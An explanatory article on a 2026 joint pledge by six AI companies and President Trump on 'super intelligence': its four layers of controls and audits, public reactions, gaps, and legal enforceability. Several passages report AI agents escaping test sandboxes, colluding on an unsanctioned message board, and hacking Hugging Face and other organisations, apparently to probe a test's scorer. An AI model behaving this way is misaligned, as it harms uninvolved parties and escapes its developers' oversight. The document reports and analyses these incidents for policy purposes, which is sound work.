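# Joint pledges by AI companies on superintelligence: what they commit to, what they signal and what they leave open

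## What joint pledges on superintelligence are and how the 2026 accord came about

A joint pledge by AI companies is a public text in which competing developers promise, in the same words, to take precautions with their technology. Such a pledge is a voluntary commitment when no law requires it and the text names no penalty for breaking it. The most prominent recent example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed in Washington on 29 September 2026. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic (the developer of the Claude models), Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI (the developer of ChatGPT), Elon Musk for xAI (now part of his company SpaceX), and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. In the one-page text, the companies commit to internal safety controls, a team that checks those controls,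 an outside auditor and a supervising committee of the board.

The commitments concern frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The term has no fixed threshold, and a model that was at the frontier two years ago may look ordinary today. Developers train such a model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They adjust a very large number of internal values until its output fits the examples and feedback they supply, and the result can differ from what they intended. Alignment is the degree to which a model pursues what its developers and users intend. A coding model told to make a program pass its tests is poorly aligned if it rewrites the tests instead of fixing the program. Misalignment can do more harm in agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own by running software and using networks, because an agent can take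 actions such as breaking into a computer, while a chatbot only gives a bad answer.

### Two meanings of "super intelligence"

The idea of superintelligence is much older than the accord. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would surpass any human at every intellectual activity, and reasoned that it could design still better machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the modern term in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Researchers and companies still use it in roughly that way, to mean AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Business Today, in *'AI is like fake news'*, describes it as a theoretical stage beyond artificial general intelligence, the usual term for AI that matches humans in all areas.

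The US government gave "superintelligence" a second meaning on the day of the accord. Hours after lunch with the executives, Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy papers. They need not alter older regulations or contracts. Hindustan Times printed the full text in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, including a clause under which the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms in any applicable setting.

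Section 3 of Trump's order gives "Super Intelligence" the meaning that federal law already gives to "artificial intelligence", so the new name sets no new standard of ability. That definition, which Counsel Stack reproduces in *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*, covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. Spam filters and services that suggest films plausibly fit it. The president's science adviser has 60 days to propose a different definition, and the old one applies until Trump or Congress replaces it.

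The terminology changed quickly. An order Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) in the Federal Register, still used "artificial intelligence" in its title. The official reason for dropping the term is that current systems go well beyond what the field's founders imagined. Trump himself said, "We're using the word super because the other word is a fake word," as Hindustan Times quoted him in *Self-policing, internal checks*. The newspaper's reporting on the order also pointed to public relations, citing a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71% of respondents preferred stricter guardrails on AI and 73% said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

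The accord places duties on companies that train and deploy frontier models, and these duties cover the models they sell now. The new term appears only in the title, as The Free Press Journal noted in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, and it could mislead readers who take it in Bostrom's older sense of a machine beyond human ability. The duties would also cover such a machine if one of the companies built it, but none of the four commitments singles out that case or changes when a model reaches that level.

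### Warnings, commitments and calls on governments

Joint texts on advanced AI, often grouped together as "AI safety pledges", differ in who signs them and who would have to act afterwards.

Some statements about AI risk are warnings by individuals, which describe a danger but commit nobody to act. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, were among the signatories. Other statements are commitments by companies about their own conduct. In July 2023 seven companies made promises to the Biden White House that included letting independent experts test their systems before release, according to a newspaper report that Voonze reposted as *OpenAI, Google and other companies sign White House pledge over AI risks*. Still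 others call on governments to act. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, and its co-signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

The accord is a commitment by companies. Its signatories write in the closing lines that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", and an executive who signs such a sentence speaks for the firm and its budget. Signing a warning doesn't commit the firm to anything, so an executive can call AI an extinction risk one day and approve a larger training run the next without breaking a promise.

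Two features make the accord slightly harder to classify as a company pledge. The President also signed it, although all the work falls to the companies, and the text mentions possible legislation. *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, from IANS, quotes the relevant sentence in full: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." This wording allows for a future law but does not ask governments to pass one.

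### The incidents of summer 2026

The accord followed a series of cases in which AI agents broke into computer systems that their developers had not meant them to access. The first to become widely known was an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that a swarm of its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

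The agents had been taking a test of their hacking ability. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, published its findings on the incident in August as a *Brief independent investigation*. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI was supposed to have isolated from one another, had been exchanging messages on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main motive was to understand how the test's scorer worked. If that is right, the episode was a failure of alignment as well as security, because the agents were still working on their assignment when they attacked an uninvolved company.

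Other developers then reported cases of their own. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counts four in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Anthropic disclosed three of these on 30 July, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), and the fourth in September. In early August, Meta reported an incident in which a model had reached beyond its test environment. The developers themselves disclosed the Anthropic and Meta cases, so the public record may well omit incidents that companies did not find or chose not to publish.

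These incidents shaped the accord's first commitment, which includes controls to ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. Mascellino ties that language to the disclosures. AI safety documents had covered cybersecurity for years, but they usually focused on the risk that criminals would use a model to attack someone. In the accord, the signatories also promise to prevent attacks that no human ordered.

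### Calls to slow down, and a president opposed to limits

The executives who later signed the accord disagreed about what the incidents meant. In September, Amodei called for the leading firms to slow their development of the technology, which people in the industry call pacing. Altman and Musk also spoke in favour of letting safety measures catch up. Huang and Zuckerberg played down the fear of runaway AI and stressed each company's responsibility for its own products, as AP reported in *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

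The accord is closer to Huang and Zuckerberg on this point. Its opening states that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", and none of the four commitments mentions a slower pace. The accord probably focuses on controls and audits because both camps could accept them. Outside auditing is part of what Amodei wants, and Huang could agree to it because an audit need not delay anything. No published account of the drafting confirms this explanation.

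The companies also faced outside pressure. The Korea Times reported in *Trump touts AI boss pledge to self-regulate* (2026) that a former employee of both OpenAI and Anthropic had warned publicly that the industry was moving faster than safety reviews allowed, and that voters were pressing lawmakers to curb AI over jobs and social upheaval. AI data centres had become an issue in both parties' midterm campaigns. On 28 September, the day before the meeting, OpenAI cancelled the release of its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests showed it did not meet the company's safety standards.

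Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as a stopgap in the absence of federal legislation, which Trump opposes and Congress is deadlocked over. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that the technology had "rendered obsolete" the House AI task force's proposals. Defenders of the accord can therefore fairly compare it with having no federal measure in the autumn of 2026, though its critics compare it with the law they think Congress should pass.

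### What the signatories and the President said on 29 September

Trump began the day at the launch of a government chatbot, where he rejected calls for guardrails and promised that he would "never stifle" AI, AP reported. He expects AI's effects to exceed those of the industrial revolution. He then hosted a lunch for 31 guests at the White House. Vice President JD Vance, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Speaker Johnson attended, as did some technology executives who did not sign the accord. Someone other than Altman signed for OpenAI; Altman gave the keynote at the company's developer conference that day. Trump posted the accord on Truth Social late on Tuesday.

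After lunch the group spoke to reporters for about half an hour. Roll Call's transcript, *Press Gaggle* (2026), shows that Trump spoke 57% of the words and Amodei spoke 110 words. When a reporter asked whether the accord was binding in any way, Trump gave the reply that made the headlines: "I think it's morally binding, yeah." He also compared the document to a constitution.

Trump also said that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" and that the companies "understand that they have to self-police", as AP reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. His reason for leaving the work to them was that the models are complex and hard for an outsider to examine. He pointed to the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA to deal with misuse of the models. Duball noted that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business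 practices.

Trump's argument about complexity is in tension with the text he had just signed. The accord's third commitment is to engage an independent external auditor or evaluator, which assumes that outsiders can usefully examine a developer's controls. The two positions are compatible only if the auditor works with the company's cooperation, which is what the accord provides for.

Zuckerberg gave the fullest account of the accord's contents. He said the aim was to give the public and customers confidence that the technology "works in the way that we intend", and he described the internal controls, layers of auditing and review by company boards. He presented the accord as a minimum to build on, calling it "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to" (The Hitavada, *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'*, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns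 day of accelerating ambition*, attributes "a start" to Amodei, but The Hitavada and Duball both attribute it to Zuckerberg.

Amodei was the most reserved of the four men whose remarks drew most attention. He praised the benefits of AI, then said that "the technology has very real risks" and that the mechanism for addressing them "is still under discussion". Since he had just signed a text containing four such mechanisms, this suggests that he considered them insufficient, though he did not say so outright. He also used Trump's language of competition, saying that the companies needed to work together "to make sure that we can win and we can win safely".

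Huang said "There's no conflict between innovation, technology and safety" and described the developers as "moving together as one". Basu quotes a related remark from the same event: "Safety is how trust is earned." On this view, companies have a commercial reason to make their models safe because customers will not buy what they do not trust, so a voluntary pledge can work without penalties. But customers must be able to tell a safe model from an unsafe one, and the summer's incidents became known only after the models had broken into other people's systems.

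Under the accord, each company's internal team, its external auditor and a committee of its own board assess the company. The companies also promise to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, but they do not agree to assess one another. Musk therefore described the accord inaccurately when he said the executives had agreed to be "grading each other's homework", which he thought much better than each company grading only its own.

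People outside the group were divided as well. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Shri Narayanan, a professor of engineering at the University of Southern California, told AP that the accord balances regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including in safety methods. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that anyone should put "so much faith in self-policing" after the hacking disclosures, because the consequences of such failures will grow as the models improve. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, objected to the approach itself, arguing that only legal liability, regulation and a change in race dynamics, the competitive pressure on developers to cut safety work, can reduce the risks.

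Trump proposed oversight in addition to self-policing. He said he would name someone within days to oversee the agreement, after consulting the industry, and he spoke of a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". He did not say who would sit on the committee or what it could do if a company broke its pledge.

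## What the accord asks of its signatories

The accord, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", consists of a short preamble, four "layers of controls and audits", a promise to hold regular meetings and a closing passage on possible legislation. It does not mention Trump's proposed committee or any other public body that would supervise the companies.

### The preamble and its verbs

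The signatories first state their belief that each developer has to make its own technology safe and earn the trust of the people who use it or live with it. This responsibility is individual, so if one signatory's agent breaks into a hospital's network, the other five have not broken any promise. In the next sentence, quoted in full in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the signatories state that companies "training and deploying frontier models" need "robust internal processes and controls" so that their technology behaves as intended and they find and fix problems promptly.

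The signatories then write that they "believe each company should implement" the four layers. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Connor Martin, a former Treasury official whose team negotiated binding security agreements with companies, argues that a government lawyer would strike "believe" and "should" from such an agreement because they are unfalsifiable. Nobody can prove that an executive lacks a belief, and a company that omits what it "should" do has not clearly broken its word. He found the word "will" only in the promise to meet regularly.

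Martin is right about that sentence, but the closing line, which says the companies "are committed to doing this", is firmer. "This" can only refer to implementing the controls and audits, so the companies did commit to the four layers, though only as precisely as each layer is described.

### Internal controls

The company itself is responsible for the first layer, in practice through the staff who train, test and run its models. They must put "robust internal controls" in place. According to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, these controls must monitor the models' capabilities and alignment "during training and deployment" and ensure that the models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

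The duty to monitor is much weaker than the duty to prevent hacking. To monitor its model's knowledge of chemical weapons, a company has to find out how extensive that knowledge is, but it does not have to remove it or withhold the model. The hacking clause, by contrast, specifies a result the controls are supposed to achieve, and it is the only place in the four layers where the signatories describe something a model must not do.

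Monitoring must cover "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". The words "areas like" make these examples, so a company may add nuclear weapons, mass persuasion or the automation of AI research, but does not have to. Business Standard reads the list as a focus on capabilities with particularly serious consequences rather than an attempt to name every risk.

"Robust" is even vaguer. One developer might have a person approve every command before an agent runs it on an outside network, while another checks a sample of the logs once a week, and both could call their controls robust. Luiza Jarovsky, a specialist in AI governance, points out in Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* that the signatories define neither "robust internal controls" nor "alignment" and propose no way of measuring them.

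It is also unclear whose intentions determine what counts as "unintended". A criminal who uses a model to enter a bank's network intends the break-in, but the developer does not. If the developer's intentions count, the clause covers criminal misuse as well as agents acting on their own. The drafters were probably thinking mainly of runaway agents, given the summer's incidents. On that narrower reading, a company would only have to monitor how useful its models are to criminals.

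### The internal checking team

Under the second layer, each company has to "empower an internal team" to make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work and that any issues get fixed. The team presumably has to produce reports, since the fourth layer provides for a board committee to receive them, but the signatories do not specify the reports' content or frequency. "Empower" could mean giving the team the authority to stop a training run, or permission to raise a concern with the executive who has that authority.

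This layer does not include the word "independent", so the team may report to the same managers who decide when a model goes on sale. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that many developers already have internal safety teams. Some signatories may therefore be able to meet this part of the accord without hiring or reassigning anyone.

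The team assesses whether the controls operate "as intended". The accord uses this phrase throughout, applying it to the technology in the preamble and to the controls in the second and third layers. The difference matters because a control can work exactly as designed and still be too weak, like a fire alarm that is set to sound at 200 degrees and stays silent while a room fills with smoke.

The signatories conclude that the four layers together will give people confidence in the technology, and Zuckerberg repeated this in a post that The Western Journal reproduces. But that follows only if the controls are good enough, and neither the internal team nor the external auditor has the explicit task of judging whether they are.

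### The external auditor or evaluator

The third layer requires the company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended. An auditor usually checks whether an organisation follows its stated procedures, while an evaluator usually tests the model directly, for example by trying to make it assist with a cyberattack. Each company can choose either one, and the accord requires only an assessment of the controls, so a company could comply without letting an outsider test any of its models.

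The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* considers the provision for auditors the most interesting part of the accord, because it applies a principle familiar from banking and other industries that management should not be the only judge of whether its own controls work. The article notes that the accord has no rules on an auditor's qualifications, independence, test methods or reporting, and that the government neither selects nor approves auditors. In the article's view, an evaluator whom a company hires and pays can still do a meaningful review, but its credibility depends on safeguards that have not yet been written.

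Crowell & Moring compare the accord's audit promise with new California laws that set up a process for validating AI auditors. The accord contains no equivalent process, and the signatories do not specify which records or systems an auditor may see.

Politics could complicate the choice of auditor too. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Trump officials had distrusted the groups best suited to this work because many reviewers have ties to effective altruism. Supporters of that movement try to calculate how to do the most good and generally favour slower AI development. A company might therefore face complaints about its auditor's opinions as well as about who pays the fee.

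For this layer, the accord requires only an external party and does not mention continuing access to a developer. Some accounts credit it with more. In WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026), Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who previously led responsible AI policy at Google, described the new measures as including an independent evaluator "inside the companies". That is closer to an embedded evaluator, an independent assessor with continuing, employee-like access to a developer. Nautilus recounts that Amodei had called for permanent embedded evaluators two weeks earlier and that Altman had committed OpenAI to them. On this point, Anthropic and OpenAI had therefore already promised more than they signed on 29 September.

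### The board committee

The fourth layer requires each company to "designate an independent committee of the board of directors". The committee oversees the teams that operate the controls, receives reports from them and from the auditors and evaluators, and ensures that the company fixes any issues they identify.

A board committee can help when safety and sales conflict. An engineer who finds a dangerous flaw a week before a launch may be unable to raise it beyond a manager with a revenue target. The committee gives the engineer a way to report it to people who can overrule that manager. The National Law Review values the committee for this reason, but adds that the signatories do not say how it should operate or what it must do when an auditor reports a serious problem.

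Under American stock-exchange rules, an "independent" director is roughly one who does not work for the company and has no material relationship with it. The accord does not refer to those rules, and even a committee that met them might depend on a controlling shareholder. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg holds most of the votes, so directors who are independent of management still need his support to keep their seats.

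"Designate" also allows a company to name a committee it already has. OpenAI's board set up a safety and security committee in 2024, which might qualify with few changes. Describing the accord as a whole, Mehta told WBOI that it builds on measures companies had already taken voluntarily. Building on existing measures makes compliance more likely but limits how much the accord can change what companies do.

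### Regular meetings and possible laws

In addition to the four layers, the companies promise to meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices" for the safety of their systems. At these meetings they could settle the meaning of "robust" or agree on what an audit must cover. They do not promise to publish the standards, follow them or invite anyone else, and they do not specify how often they will meet. Meetings among competitors also raise antitrust questions.

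The signatories then say that it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law. Crowell & Moring read this as withholding support for immediate legislation. The National Law Review is more hopeful and suggests that Congress could use the four layers as the outline of a statute, with regulators adding minimum standards for auditors.

Nautilus reports a much harsher paraphrase by Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of the AI industry, in which the companies agree not to be regulated, agree to give the public no voice and ask for trust. The accord's text contains no government promise not to regulate, and the companies' commitment does not depend on one. The paraphrase may still be a fair account of the politics, since Trump opposes new rules.

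### A worked example: an agent that leaves its test environment

A concrete case makes the wording easier to judge. Suppose a signatory tests a new agent's hacking skills in a sandbox, a closed imitation of a company network, but an employee has misconfigured it. The agent finds a route to the internet, and an hour later it is reading files on a web-hosting firm's server. The case resembles the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer.

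The agent has accessed a technical system in an unintended way, which the internal controls should have prevented. It is less clear that the company has broken its promise, because it promised robust controls to ensure that this would not happen and can reply that its controls were robust but failed once. The test also took place after training and before release, so the company could argue that its duty to monitor "during training and deployment" did not apply. The hacking clause is not limited to those stages, but the company still decides how closely its staff watch a test and how fast an alert must reach someone who can disconnect the agent.

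The internal team would then have to find out why the sandbox and the monitoring failed, and make sure they are repaired. Correcting the faulty setting would count as a remedy. The team might instead decide that the main problem is the agent's readiness to attack an uninvolved firm, which would require retraining at far greater cost. The accord's wording supports either conclusion, and the company may continue its tests while the team decides.

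An external auditor who compared the sandbox with its specification would probably find the error, but the accord does not require an assessment after an incident or before the next test. A company that has booked its annual audit for the following spring can wait until then. The auditor's findings would go to the board committee, which would have to make sure the company fixed the error. The committee could also delay the model's release but would not be required to.

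The hosting firm has no role in this process. The accord does not require the company to tell the firm, the public, the government or the other five signatories about the break-in, although the law might. In July the victim, Hugging Face, disclosed the attack before OpenAI did, and that could happen again without a clear breach of the accord.

### What the text omits

Despite its title, the accord does not define superintelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, take the term to mean AI in general. The accord also does not define "frontier model", which matters more because a company could decide that a smaller or cheaper model falls outside the accord even if that model can also run agents on the internet.

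The accord also sets no capability thresholds, which are stated levels of model ability that require extra safeguards or a halt, such as the ability to guide an untrained person through making a pathogen. The same four layers therefore apply to a model slightly better than last year's and to one that could do serious damage. Each company decides whether and when to tighten its controls as its models improve.

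The accord also has no clause requiring a company to stop. The signatories promise to remedy issues, but the text does not cover issues they can't remedy or the period before a remedy is ready. It has no provision on pacing, as Marcus also observed.

The public would learn little from the audits as the accord describes them. Companies need not publish the reports, so customers may have to rely on a company's own account of the result, as The National Law Review warns. The accord also doesn't require companies to report incidents. Crowell & Moring describes a wave of state laws that go further, requiring safety plans, reports of critical incidents and, in Illinois, safety audits.

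Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, called the accord "deeply unimpressive" because it lets companies define safety for themselves and attaches no consequences to a breach. The accord also sets no deadline for companies to put any of the layers in place.

The National Law Review finds the omissions understandable in a short voluntary agreement and argues that a duty to have effective controls and independent tests may stay useful longer than detailed technical rules. That is a good reason to leave out test methods, which researchers revise constantly, but it does not explain why the companies left out publication and incident reporting. A promise to tell a victim about a break-in within three days, for example, would not go out of date as models improved.

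### How the wording compares with the pledges of 2023 and 2024

Companies had previously accepted some of the duties missing from the accord. The eight commitments that the Biden White House announced in July 2023 included tests by internal and external "red teams" (people who try to make a model misbehave) and public reports on the abilities and limits of significant new models. The companies also promised to share information about dangerous capabilities with one another and with governments. Martin considers the accord close in spirit to the 2023 commitments but less detailed.

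In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework and to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced. The companies also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards could keep its risks below those thresholds.

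| | White House commitments, July 2023 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | The accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original signers | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
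| Models covered | Generative models more powerful than any released at the time | General-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones | "Frontier models", with no definition |
| Outside checks | External red-teaming of major new models | External evaluations "as appropriate" | External auditor or evaluator of the controls |
| Responsibility inside the company | No specific body | Governance framework with assigned roles | Checking team and independent board committee |
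| Risk thresholds | None | Each company sets its own | None |
| Duty to halt | None | Yes, if safeguards cannot keep risks below the thresholds | None |
| Publication | Reports on significant new models | Safety framework and information on how the company applies it, with exceptions | None |
| Information for governments | Safety risks and dangerous capabilities | More detail than the public receives | None |

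The accord is the most specific of the three pledges about who inside a company must check the safety work. Neither earlier pledge required a board committee or a separate team to test the controls. Its hacking clause is also more direct than anything in the earlier pledges, although the 2023 signers agreed to examine how models use tools and interact with other systems.

The Seoul text was much stronger than the accord on what should happen when the checks go badly. Its promise to halt had a weakness, because each company chose its own thresholds and could set them high. Even so, a company that published a threshold gave outsiders something to compare with its later conduct, and the accord provides nothing similar.

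All six signatories had accepted the Seoul commitments, five at the summit and Nvidia later. They did not withdraw them in September 2026, so on paper the commitments still stand alongside the accord. But the signatories did not repeat them either, even though their own agents had recently broken into other organisations' systems.

### Who signed and which companies the accord covers

Far more people attended the lunch than signed the accord. According to Hindustan Times, the guests who did not sign included Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella, Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir. The newspaper gives no reason. Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026) also reports that Bezos and representatives of Microsoft and Palantir attended.

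Amazon and Microsoft are the most notable companies that did not sign, because both signed the 2023 and 2024 commitments and train their own large models. Zuckerberg's statement that the leaders of "every major American lab" have committed is therefore true only if those two do not count as major labs. No company from outside the United States signed the accord either, whereas the Seoul list included companies from China, France, Canada, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

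Nvidia develops some models, but most of its business is selling the chips that other companies use to train theirs. The four layers apply to each company's own models, so Nvidia has not promised to check what its customers do with its chips.

Many more companies deploy frontier models than train them, and Crowell & Moring leave open whether deployers will adopt the accord. Deployers have little reason to think the wording covers them, because the preamble refers to companies "training *and* deploying" frontier models. A bank that rents a model to answer its customers, for example, cannot monitor how the developer trained it, and nobody signed the accord on the bank's behalf.

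The bank's use of the model may still fall under the developer's duty to monitor its models during deployment. The developer can do this when the model runs on its own servers, where its staff can see unusual activity. But when a developer publishes a model's weights (the numerical values that make it work), as Meta and Nvidia have done, anyone can run a copy on their own machines, and the developer cannot monitor it.

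## What legal force the accord has and what antitrust risk it carries

The accord names no court, regulator or penalty, so a signatory that never hires an auditor faces no fine under it. It is probably not a contract either, because American courts usually look for an exchange in which each side gives something in return, and the government promised the companies nothing. The six companies made the same promise together, which might count as an exchange among them, but its terms are probably too vague for a judge to enforce. Even if the accord were a contract, normally only a party to it could sue, and Meta has little reason to sue OpenAI over a weak audit.

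The promise can still have legal consequences, because other laws apply to what companies tell people and how carefully they behave. A company that tells customers an outside auditor has checked its controls is making a statement of fact, and it may be liable if that statement is false, even though no law required it to hire an auditor.

### Deceived customers

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under its 1983 policy statement on deception, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and was material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that a customer lost money.

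The FTC would find it easiest to pursue a company that advertised an independent audit and never had one. A company that signed the accord and then did nothing would be harder to pursue, because a broken promise is not necessarily a lie. The FTC would have to show that the company never meant to keep its word, or that it kept presenting itself as compliant when it knew otherwise. A company whose auditor looked at a tenth of its controls would be harder still to pursue, since the accord does not specify how much an audit must cover.

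Privacy law offers the closest precedent. The FTC repeatedly acted against companies that falsely claimed to take part in Privacy Shield, a voluntary programme for handling personal data from Europe. Officials could check those claims against written principles and a public list of certified companies, neither of which the accord has. The FTC has also brought cases over exaggerated claims about AI products, including one in 2024 against Evolv, which makes AI security scanners. No known case concerns a joint pledge on AI safety.

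The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception under section 5. It obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company violates it. Customers cannot sue under section 5 and have to rely on state consumer laws. In November 2026, a federal magistrate judge in California narrowed one such case, a proposed class action over Anthropic's marketing, but let the rest proceed, finding the advertising "plausibly misleading" (Atkins, 2026, *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates*). That case is about how much use of Claude the expensive plans include, which subscribers can count. A subscriber who complained about a missing safety audit would probably have to show that the audit had influenced the purchase, which would be difficult because few people choose a chatbot based on who audits it.

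On 30 September, the day after the signing, an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers (Reuters, *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). According to Axios, the inquiry had already been running for weeks, so it did not begin as a check on the accord. The FTC could still compare the companies' new promises with their conduct. This may be complicated because its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, which is supposed to consult the companies his agency is investigating. Trump announced the force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities, and Crowell & Moring list Ferguson among its four leaders.

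### Misled investors

Investors have stronger legal tools than customers. Under Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule on securities fraud, a shareholder must prove that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement about something material, and that the shareholder relied on the statement and lost money because of it. Knowledge or recklessness is usually the hardest part to prove.

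Investors have less to prove when a company first sells shares to the public. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 covers the registration statement, the document that contains the prospectus. A buyer has to show that the registration statement included a material untruth or misleading omission when it took effect, but not that anyone intended to mislead. The company itself cannot avoid liability by proving that it acted in good faith.

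Anthropic's planned share offering is the most immediate test of the accord's legal force. The offering could value the company at about $1.4 trillion, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. If a prospectus said that an independent auditor assesses the company's controls, and the auditor had not started work, buyers could point to a specific false statement. If it said only that the company intends to appoint an auditor, they would have a much weaker case. Lawyers who draft a prospectus therefore have a reason to use more exact wording than the accord does.

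Companies often defeat such claims by arguing that a phrase was puffery, meaning praise so general that no sensible investor would rely on it. "Robust internal controls" could well count as puffery. The accord's use of "believe" doesn't rule out liability. In *Omnicare* (2015) the Supreme Court held that a statement of opinion in a registration statement can be actionable if the speaker did not hold the opinion, or misled investors by leaving out facts about its basis. An internal email calling the audits useless could therefore matter in court if the company had repeated its stated belief in them to investors.

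The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies' disclosures to investors, has penalised investment advisers for false claims about their use of AI. In 2025 its Investor Advisory Committee also recommended that the SEC require companies to disclose how their boards oversee AI, according to Crowell & Moring. Under such a rule, investors could read about the accord's fourth layer and sue over it. As with consumer deception law, no known ruling applies securities law to a joint AI pledge.

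### Victims of a break-in

The web-hosting firm in the earlier example, whose server a signatory's agent entered during a test, is neither a customer nor an investor, so it would probably sue for negligence. It would have to prove that the developer owed it a duty of care, that the developer took less care than a reasonable company would, that this caused the break-in, and that the law compensates the kind of harm it suffered.

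The accord is most useful for the second of these. Six leading companies have endorsed the view that a frontier developer needs the four layers, so a developer without them would have to explain why it thought they were unnecessary. But complying with the accord would not prove that a company had been careful. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats had lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radio to receive weather warnings. A federal appeals court found the owners liable even though most tug owners did not provide radios at the time, reasoning that an entire industry can lag behind what is reasonable.

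The accord's value as evidence of negligence also depends on when the harm occurred. Federal courts do not admit safety improvements made after an accident as proof of earlier negligence, since companies might otherwise hesitate to make them. A judge could apply that rule to the accord in a case about the July attack on Hugging Face, which came before it. The rule would not help a signatory whose agent broke into a company in December, after the accord was made.

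The hosting firm might still lose on the other points. The law is largely unsettled on whether a developer owes a duty to a stranger whose computers its agent enters, and many states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, which could include the staff time and lost customers that follow a break-in. Two bills in Congress, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, would make such claims easier. They would give victims of hacking a right to sue the operators and developers of AI agents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

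### Laws that require similar things

Several governments already require by law some of what the accord leaves voluntary. Illinois comes closest to the accord's third layer, because SB 315 requires safety audits of frontier developers. New York's RAISE Act requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Because a missing audit or report is itself a violation, officials in these states don't need to prove that anyone was misled.

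SB 813 and AB 1405, signed in the autumn of 2026, created California's process for validating AI auditors. These laws address auditors rather than developers, and validating auditors does not by itself require a developer to use one.

The EU's AI Act applies to American companies that offer their models in Europe. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that is presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These developers must evaluate their models, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

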